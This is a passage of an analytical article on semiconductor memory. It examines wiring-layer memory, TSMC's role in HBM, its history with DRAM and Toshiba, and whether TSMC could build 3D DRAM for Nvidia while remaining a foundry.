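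If the figures are right, the memory would need refreshing about a quarter as often as ordinary DRAM and could probably run at the same voltage as the logic below it. But it would be too slow to replace all the SRAM in a processor. A processor's fastest caches have to respond within a few clock cycles, and the new memory's 8 nanoseconds is 24 cycles at 3 gigahertz. By comparison, one of TSMC's 3-nanometre SRAM designs runs at 3.6 gigahertz, or about 0.28 nanoseconds per cycle. The new memory would suit the largest and slowest level of cache, where designers already accept delays of several tens of cycles in return for capacity.

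A single cell accessed every 8 nanoseconds would reach the endurance figure of 100 trillion accesses in just over nine days, while SRAM has no comparable limit. Real programs would take longer because they spread their accesses over many cells, and the true limit may be much higher because engineers often stop such tests before anything fails.

### Why this is not 3D DRAM

| Memory | Parts per bit | Position | Refresh |
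|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Six transistors | In the logic chip's silicon | No |
| 1T-SRAM | One transistor, one flat capacitor | In the logic chip's silicon | Yes, but hidden |
| Embedded DRAM of 1999 | One transistor, one stacked capacitor | In and just above the logic chip's silicon | Yes |
| Wiring-layer memory | One transistor, one capacitor | In the logic chip's wiring | Yes |
| 3D DRAM | Usually one transistor, one capacitor | In many layers of a separate memory chip | Yes |

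Wiring-layer memory and 3D DRAM are easy to confuse because both store bits as charge and place cells above one another or above other circuits. According to 快科技, wiring-layer memory is meant to address a shortage of cache inside the logic chip, while 3D DRAM is meant to address a shortage of main memory.

A single layer of cells as small as TSMC's 0.009-square-micron one would hold about 11 gigabytes if it covered an entire 800-square-millimetre processor. The real figure would be much lower, because the processor needs most of that wiring. By comparison, Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM4.

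快科技 also argues that wiring-layer memory and 3D DRAM together would make AI chips less dependent on HBM. A larger cache would avoid some accesses to main memory, but a model that fills hundreds of gigabytes would still have to be stored elsewhere, so wiring-layer memory alone would not end Nvidia's dependence on the three big memory makers.

It also fits easily into TSMC's existing business. The memory would be part of a processor that the customer designs, and TSMC would sell the memory as an option on a logic process, as it did with embedded DRAM in 1999.

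### TSMC's part in HBM

Embedded DRAM gave logic a wide, short connection to memory by putting both on one chip. HBM achieves something similar with separate chips, so logic and memory makers can each use the process they know best. TSMC makes the processor, then uses its CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packaging to mount it next to the HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board.

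A fault at this stage can ruin a finished processor and several expensive memory stacks, so TSMC has to work closely with the memory companies. TSMC (2023) said it had worked closely with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix on HBM3 and HBM3E, the generations before HBM4.

SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E. For HBM4, it planned to use TSMC's advanced logic process under a memorandum of understanding the two companies signed in April 2024, according to the SK hynix announcement carried by TechPowerUp. This would let SK hynix fit more functions into the base die and adapt the stack to individual customers. The two companies also agreed to make SK hynix's HBM work better with CoWoS.

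SK hynix still makes the DRAM chips and stacks them on TSMC's base die. TSMC can then mount the finished stack beside a processor.

According to SemiAnalysis, a logic process is better for the base die because its smaller transistors and additional metal layers fit more circuitry into the same area. Samsung made the same change for HBM4 but used SF4, a logic process from its own foundry. The operating voltage fell from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4.

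TSMC did not have the whole base-die business in 2026. Samsung had its own foundry, and Micron made its first HBM4 base dies itself, though it said in September 2025 that it would use TSMC for the next version, HBM4E. Nvidia reportedly asked all three memory makers to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for its custom HBM. If they did, TSMC would have a much larger share of the business, and Samsung would have to buy an important part from its main foundry rival.

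TSMC earns money from base dies and packaging, while the memory company sells the stack, so TSMC does not share in the high DRAM prices of 2026.

### The sale of Toshiba's memory business

Toshiba put its memory business up for sale in early 2017 to cover losses from nuclear power. The business made flash, not DRAM, and sold it under its own name. In February, after the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei listed TSMC among more than ten possible bidders, TSMC told DIGITIMES that it did not comment on market speculation.

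The following month, Nikkei cited sources at Foxconn, the Taiwanese iPhone assembler, who said it had chosen TSMC as its partner in a bid for a majority stake in Toshiba's memory unit. Caixin Global's *Foxconn, TSMC Eye Joint Bid for Toshiba Memory Unit* (2017) put the unit's value at $20 billion.

On TSMC's earnings call of 13 April, an analyst asked about its strategy for discrete memory, or memory sold as separate chips. Mark Liu, co-chief executive with Wei, replied that discrete memory was a commodity business, which TSMC was not in and "at this point" did not intend to enter. Neither the analyst nor Liu mentioned Toshiba. The next day, TSMC confirmed that it would not bid, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC updates* (2017).

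In June, Morris Chang told shareholders that TSMC's team had studied Toshiba for six to seven weeks and "talked to every key person", but had found no synergy with TSMC's long-term strategy, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Remains Open to New Businesses, Despite Strong Growth* (2017). So the reports of TSMC's interest had been right, although the company never made an offer.

If the study ended shortly before the April announcement, it began in late February or early March, while TSMC was refusing to comment or soon afterwards. TSMC's November 2026 reply about 3D DRAM reportedly also included a refusal to comment on rumours. In 2017, at least, such a refusal did not rule out a serious study, though that study led to nothing.

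Mark Liu's answer on the call was much more direct than the 2026 statement. He named the business and said TSMC did not intend to enter it, though he limited his answer to the present. TSMC had sounded more open in 2006. *TSMC open to flash production* (Sung, Wu and Lam) reports that Rick Tsai, then TSMC's chief executive and a former head of Vanguard, said flash production fitted the company's long-term strategy. He may have meant flash inside logic chips. Wei said that TSMC was the largest provider of that kind of flash by 2017.

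In June, Toshiba chose a consortium that included the American investment firm Bain Capital as its preferred bidder, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA). A group led by Bain, with money from SK hynix, completed the purchase a year later. The business is now called Kioxia.

### Mark Liu's remark in 2018

Mark Liu succeeded Chang as chairman in June 2018. That September he told Nikkei that TSMC "will not rule out the possibility" of buying a memory chip company. He named no target, according to Design & Reuse's *Deal-shy chipmaker TSMC says it's open to memory acquisition* (2018).

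CENS's *TSMC reveals plan for memory chip acquisition* (2018) reported speculation by market watchers that TSMC might buy or invest in Nanya, or team up with Micron. They thought TSMC would benefit from having its own memory because future chips would combine more functions. Despite the headline, Liu had revealed no plan, and Nanya said it knew nothing about an acquisition.

TSMC absorbed two chipmakers in 2000, one of them a former DRAM maker. CENS and CDRinfo both overlooked these deals when they wrote that TSMC had made no notable acquisitions.

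No memory deal followed. In April 2019 Wei, by then sole chief executive, said TSMC had no plans for any acquisitions but would consider a good opportunity, according to Shilov's *TSMC: No Plans to Buy Rivals at The Moment* (2019). TSMC became more involved in memory through HBM, without buying another company.

The memory company Micron appointed Mark Liu to its board in March 2025, nine months after he retired from TSMC. A researcher at the Taiwan Industry Economics Database said Micron wanted him in order to improve its cooperation with TSMC on HBM, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

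## Could TSMC make 3D DRAM for Nvidia and still be a foundry?

TSMC could make 3D DRAM and still be a foundry if Nvidia or a memory company owned the chips, but not if TSMC sold standard DRAM under its own name. Making 3D DRAM is harder to reconcile with the word "logic" in TSMC's November reply, because TSMC would be making memory cells whoever owned them. The bigger obstacle is technical, since nobody makes 3D DRAM in volume yet and TSMC's DRAM experience from the 1990s would be of little help.

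### Three possible arrangements

| | Nvidia owns or licenses the chip | TSMC and a memory company develop it together | TSMC sells its own standard DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the design | Nvidia or its licensor, with TSMC probably owning the process | The memory company, or both | TSMC |
| Who bears the price risk | Nvidia if it must buy, TSMC if Nvidia can cancel | Mostly the company that sells the chips | TSMC |
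| Fits "dedicated foundry"? | Yes | Yes, if only the partner sells the chips | No |
| Fits "logic"? | Only if the word describes the customer | Yes, if TSMC makes only the logic part | No |

If Nvidia owned the chip, it could design the circuits that divide the memory into banks and connect it to a processor. But Nvidia has never manufactured DRAM, so it has no memory cell of its own and no process for making one. TSMC would have to develop both or license them. In TSMC's contract with Fujitsu, by contrast, the customer was an experienced DRAM maker that helped TSMC develop the process.

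Nvidia would probably have to promise to buy a certain number of wafers at an agreed price. In the earlier invented example of the price cycle, a DRAM wafer costs $4,000 to make. To earn its recent gross margin of 66.4%, TSMC would have to charge about $11,900. Nvidia would pay about half the boom price of $24,000, but nearly four times the slump price of $3,000. If the contract let Nvidia cancel its orders in a slump, TSMC would be left with an empty fab that it couldn't quickly convert to logic.

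TSMC already appears to be working with a memory company on a smaller scale. In June 2026, *台积电携手华邦供应DRAM晶圆，不再只靠三星海力士美光* (张) cited media reports that Winbond would supply finished DRAM wafers for TSMC to bond to its own logic wafers. Tens of thousands to millions of tiny copper contacts join the two. TSMC had previously relied on Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for such wafers. Winbond makes the memory cells, so TSMC can do this work while still manufacturing only logic.

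TSMC could divide the work on 3D DRAM in the same way. A memory company would make the cells, while TSMC made the control circuits on a separate wafer and bonded the two. That would fit TSMC's reply very well, but The Information's report implies that TSMC would make the cells itself. If it did, it would still be a foundry as long as its partner sold the chips.

Joint development with Samsung, SK hynix or Micron could give Nvidia more memory, but perhaps not everything it wants, because it would still depend on the same three companies.

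If TSMC sold standard DRAM itself, it would compete with those companies and bear all the risk of falling prices. Hsiao reports that industry figures in Taiwan thought TSMC was unlikely to enter DRAM on a large scale in the near term.

### Why is 3D DRAM hard to build?

As DRAM makers shrink the flat cell further, its tall, narrow capacitor is becoming very difficult to make evenly across a chip. *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking* (Patel, Koch and Xie, 2024) explains that 3D DRAM would lay the capacitors on their sides and stack them.

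A capacitor on its side takes up much more of the chip's surface than an upright one, so a few layers would not be enough. Suppose a cell in flat DRAM covers 864 square nanometres, and a cell on its side is 600 nanometres long and 50 wide. The sideways cell covers 30,000 square nanometres, so the chip would need about 35 layers to fit as many cells in the same area as flat DRAM. These dimensions are illustrative, but they show why engineers are aiming for dozens of layers or more.

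One way to build the stack goes roughly like this:

1. The fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on a wafer, as one continuous crystal.
2. It etches deep, narrow openings through all the layers.
3. It dissolves the silicon-germanium through those openings, which leaves thin sheets of silicon with gaps between them.
4. It builds a transistor and a capacitor for each cell, working sideways from the openings.
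5. It connects every layer to the control circuits, which may be on another wafer.

Growing the crystal is difficult because germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, which slightly strains each silicon-germanium layer. As the strain builds up, it can cause defects, and a defect near a transistor can let charge leak out of the cell. The etching also has to produce almost the same shape at the bottom of the stack as at the top, or cells in different layers will behave differently.

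Patel and colleagues estimate that 3D DRAM may need half as much lithography, the printing of patterns on a wafer, as flat DRAM, but much more etching and deposition. TSMC's skill in advanced lithography would therefore matter less than it does for logic chips. Its experience in bonding wafers would help if the control circuits were on a separate wafer.

The change in equipment could also help a newcomer, because the established makers would have to rebuild much of their own process. This happened in flash memory, which YMTC, a Chinese company founded in 2016, entered after flash makers had begun stacking cells. YMTC makes its control circuits on a separate wafer and bonds them to the memory. But it had heavy state support, and the older companies still make most of the world's flash.

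### How far have the memory makers got?

Most of the large makers are planning another change to flat DRAM first. They plan to stand each cell's transistor upright beneath its capacitor, which would reduce the cell's area from 6F² to 4F², where F is roughly the width of the smallest feature the process can print. This would fit 50% more cells into the same area. A 4F² chip still has only one layer of cells, so it is not 3D DRAM in the sense used here.

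The makers disagree about whether this step is worthwhile. Micron has rejected 4F² as too expensive and complex, while Samsung, SK hynix and CXMT are hurrying to bring it to market, according to 이 (2026), in *'4F²' 두고 갈라진 한·미·중 D램 삼국지… 정공법이냐 우회로냐*. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung to defend technical superiority against Chinese memory chip brands*, reports that Samsung has confirmed its own work on 4F². EconoTimes' *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options*, published on 6 December 2026, gives these targets:

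- Samsung reportedly aims to mass-produce 4F² DRAM around 2028.
- CXMT plans to have samples of 4F² DDR5 by the end of 2026.
- Micron expects volume production of its next generation of DRAM in the second half of 2027, and is developing 3D options.

Samsung plans to introduce another generation of conventional DRAM before 4F². It hopes to start installing equipment in the second quarter of 2027 and begin volume production by the end of that year, according to Tsai (2026), *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap; pilot production eyed by end-2027*.

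3D DRAM is still at the test-structure stage. In 2024 SK hynix reported a five-layer test device in which about 56% of the cells worked. In 2025 researchers at Ghent University and imec, a Belgian chip research institute, grew 120 pairs of silicon and silicon-germanium layers on a 12-inch wafer. With that many layers, the illustrative cell above could store more than three times as much as flat DRAM, but the researchers grew only the crystal and did not build working memory.

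In December 2025 the flash maker Kioxia showed eight stacked layers of working transistors made from an oxide. An oxide doesn't have to grow as a perfect crystal, so this approach avoids the problem of strain, but it still requires a good capacitor in every layer.

Patel and colleagues report that a Micron speaker at a conference in December 2023 said, with many caveats, that the industry would adopt 3D DRAM "within 10 years". An imec roadmap that Micron showed put the change between 2030 and 2035. The targets for 4F² fit those dates, since Samsung would be unlikely to start making a new flat cell in 2028 if it expected to replace it a year later. Micron may make 3D DRAM sooner if it is skipping 4F² to concentrate on it, but it has not announced a production date.

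### The 2029 target

The 2029 date for TSMC's 3D DRAM remains unconfirmed. It comes from an article by 快科技 in a section of the Chinese site iFeng where account holders post their own material. 吳 and 이 both covered The Information's report, but neither gives a date.

The 2029 date is also hard to believe if it means volume production. TSMC would have about three years to solve problems that Samsung and Micron are still working on, which is less time than it needs for a new logic technology. A first test chip that year would be much more plausible.

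### What would the 1990s experience contribute?

TSMC's old DRAM process would contribute almost nothing to 3D DRAM. Its features measured 350 nanometres, about thirty times the size of those in the latest DRAM, and it made a single layer of cells. TSMC's later embedded DRAM, which reached 65 nanometres, is closer to what 3D DRAM needs, and its current experiments with memory in a chip's wiring are closer still.

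Parekh writes that TSMC made standard memory chips until the late 2000s and reported memory revenue until 2008. He gives no source, and the revenue could have come from SRAM or other kinds of memory. Even if TSMC was still making DRAM in 2008, the technology would now be eighteen years old.

Most patents from the Fujitsu years have expired, since a patent normally lasts twenty years from the date of application. Other companies' patents from that time have expired too, but they did not cover the techniques that make 3D DRAM difficult.

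TSMC also holds newer patents on vertical memory structures, according to Parekh and Liu Pei-chen, the economist 吳 interviewed. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but doesn't give the owner the right to use anyone else's. TSMC's patents would therefore be most useful in negotiations. If Samsung, SK hynix or Micron needed some of them, TSMC could license them in exchange for the right to use that company's DRAM patents.

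A few people with DRAM experience still work at TSMC. According to TSMC's *Executives*, C.S. Yoo was deputy director of its SRAM, DRAM and embedded DRAM programme and "delivered 0.35um DRAM into production" in 1996. TSMC announced volume production for February 1997, so the 1996 date may refer to the pilot run. Yoo moved to mask-making in 1997 and is now the vice president for specialty technologies. Ray Chuang, a vice president who runs some of TSMC's fabs, was a project manager at the DRAM maker TI-Acer from 1995 to 1997. They could give useful advice on organising a DRAM project, but according to their biographies, neither has worked in DRAM for decades.

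The most useful lesson from TSMC's business with Fujitsu may be the form of the contract. Like Fujitsu, Nvidia could reserve part of a fab for several years, then sell the chips itself or use them in its own systems.

### K.C. Hsu's background

K.C. Hsu, who reportedly leads the 3D DRAM project, has much more recent experience. According to his TSMC biography, he was Micron's country manager for Taiwan, responsible for all its operations there, including two manufacturing sites, and has improved yields and transferred technology between fabs. He also once ran TSMC's first American plant.

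快科技 describes Hsu as a former chairman of Micron's Taiwanese business. His biography does not use that title, but VectorShift's *K.C. Hsu*, a short business profile, lists his position at Micron as "Chairman, Taiwan". The head of a foreign company's operations in Taiwan often also chairs its local subsidiary, so Hsu could easily have held both posts. The claim is probably right, though its only support is a secondary source.

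Hsu joined TSMC on 1 November 2021, according to the company's annual report for 2024. In 2026 he was Vice President, Advanced Packaging Technology Development, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. K.C. Hsu*. TSMC might have chosen him for 3D DRAM because he had worked at Micron, or because it expected the project to rely on stacking and bonding. The second reason would fit joint development with a memory company particularly well.

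Hsu knows how to run a DRAM business, but TSMC would also need engineers who have recently developed a DRAM cell. Many such engineers in Taiwan work for Micron, and hiring them carries legal risks. TSMC's rival UMC agreed in 2016 to develop DRAM for a Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua, and recruited engineers from Micron's Taiwanese operations. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to trade secret theft and agreed to pay a $60 million fine.

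UMC, also a foundry, did the kind of work that TSMC might do for Nvidia. It was developing DRAM for a customer that had no process of its own, and it was strongly tempted to use another company's without permission. TSMC could avoid this problem by licensing the technology or partnering with Micron.

### The case against entering

Winbond's chairman, Arthur Chiao, raised the most practical objection. He told Taiwan's Economic Daily News that a company must secure its own technology and resolve complicated patent issues before it can run a DRAM business, according to 이. Vanguard's failed attempt to develop DRAM independently in the 1990s supports his point. Chiao may not be neutral, since Winbond sells DRAM and reportedly works with TSMC, but a partner who wanted more joint work could have said the same in good faith.

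His objection applies most strongly to DRAM that TSMC would sell as its own product. A memory company could bring the technology and patents to a joint project, whereas Nvidia could only pay to license them, if someone was willing to sell licences.

Liu Pei-chen, who directs the industry database at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, does not rule out TSMC entering DRAM. She thinks Nvidia has a strong motive, because memory has become the main bottleneck for AI hardware and Korean suppliers are expensive and short of capacity. She also thinks TSMC could naturally extend its packaging technology to stacked memory. But in the short term she expects only joint development or trials of a specialised technology, because a memory fab is expensive, memory and foundry profit margins are very different, and TSMC could upset partners such as SK hynix.

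The argument about margins holds only over a whole price cycle, since memory makers were earning more than TSMC in 2026.

Her point about partners is stronger. TSMC can't finish an Nvidia accelerator without HBM stacks from a memory company, and she adds that it works closely with Samsung and Winbond on advanced packaging. If TSMC became a rival in memory, these companies might share less technical information with it or give more of their base-die work to another foundry.

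Memory makers would have trouble going much further than that, because they need TSMC's packaging to get their HBM into Nvidia's products. Refusing to cooperate would cost them sales to one of their most important customers. Competitors can also work together, as Samsung and TSMC do. Samsung's foundry competes directly with TSMC, while its memory division supplies chips for TSMC to package. A limited contract to make Nvidia's own memory would probably strain these relationships without ending them, but a large TSMC business in standard DRAM would do much more damage.

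### Micron's fab purchase as a model

Parekh offers Micron's $1.8 billion purchase of a PSMC fab site as a model for how TSMC could start. Micron announced the plan in January 2026. It mainly wanted clean-room space sooner than it could build its own, but it did not expect meaningful DRAM output from the site until the second half of 2027.

Micron already had a DRAM process to install there. Until TSMC had a 3D DRAM process, its expensive building would sit idle unless it used the space for logic or packaging.

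TSMC could afford the $1.8 billion price, which is less than 2% of the cash and securities it held in June 2026. It would be harder to find a working DRAM fab for sale during a shortage, when its owner could be earning record profits. TSMC would more likely have to buy an empty or outdated plant and then spend far more on equipment than on the building.

### How much influence does Nvidia have?

Nvidia is TSMC's biggest customer and has good reason to look for more memory. Parekh reports that SK hynix has sold all its output through 2029 and Samsung through 2027. He also reports that the chairman of SK hynix's parent group predicted shortages of more than 20% until 2030 or later, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected them to last several years. TrendForce forecasts a shorter shortage, with contract prices possibly starting to fall in 2028. Unlike Nvidia, SK benefits when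 buyers fear a long shortage.

If Huang is right, Nvidia might still want another source of memory in the 2030s, when TSMC could realistically deliver 3D DRAM. Nvidia might also benefit before then, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would have more reason to offer it good terms if they believed TSMC could become a competitor. Nvidia could therefore gain from asking TSMC to draw up plans, even if TSMC never built the fab.

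TSMC does not always do what Nvidia asks, if an account of a 2024 meeting is correct. TweakTown's *TSMC declined NVIDIA's request for a dedicated packaging manufacturing line* reports that Huang visited TSMC's headquarters and asked for a packaging line that would serve only Nvidia. TSMC's managers questioned him closely, the mood became tense, and the talks ended without an agreement. The story rests on unnamed industry sources, and TweakTown got it from another technology site, Wccftech. It is unconfirmed but plausible, because packaging capacity was extremely short at the time.

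A DRAM fab for Nvidia would be an even bigger commitment to one customer than a dedicated packaging line. If Nvidia had cancelled its packaging orders, TSMC could probably have used much of the equipment for AMD or another company, but 3D DRAM equipment would be far harder to reassign. However, a packaging line reserved for Nvidia would have taken scarce capacity from TSMC's other customers. A DRAM fab would not, because they have no DRAM capacity at TSMC to lose.

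Nvidia could remove much of TSMC's risk by paying for the fab in advance, or by agreeing to pay for its capacity even if Nvidia didn't take the chips. Without such terms, TSMC would have little reason to go beyond trials. Even with them, TSMC would need a working 3D DRAM cell. Nvidia could help fund its development, but that work might still fail.
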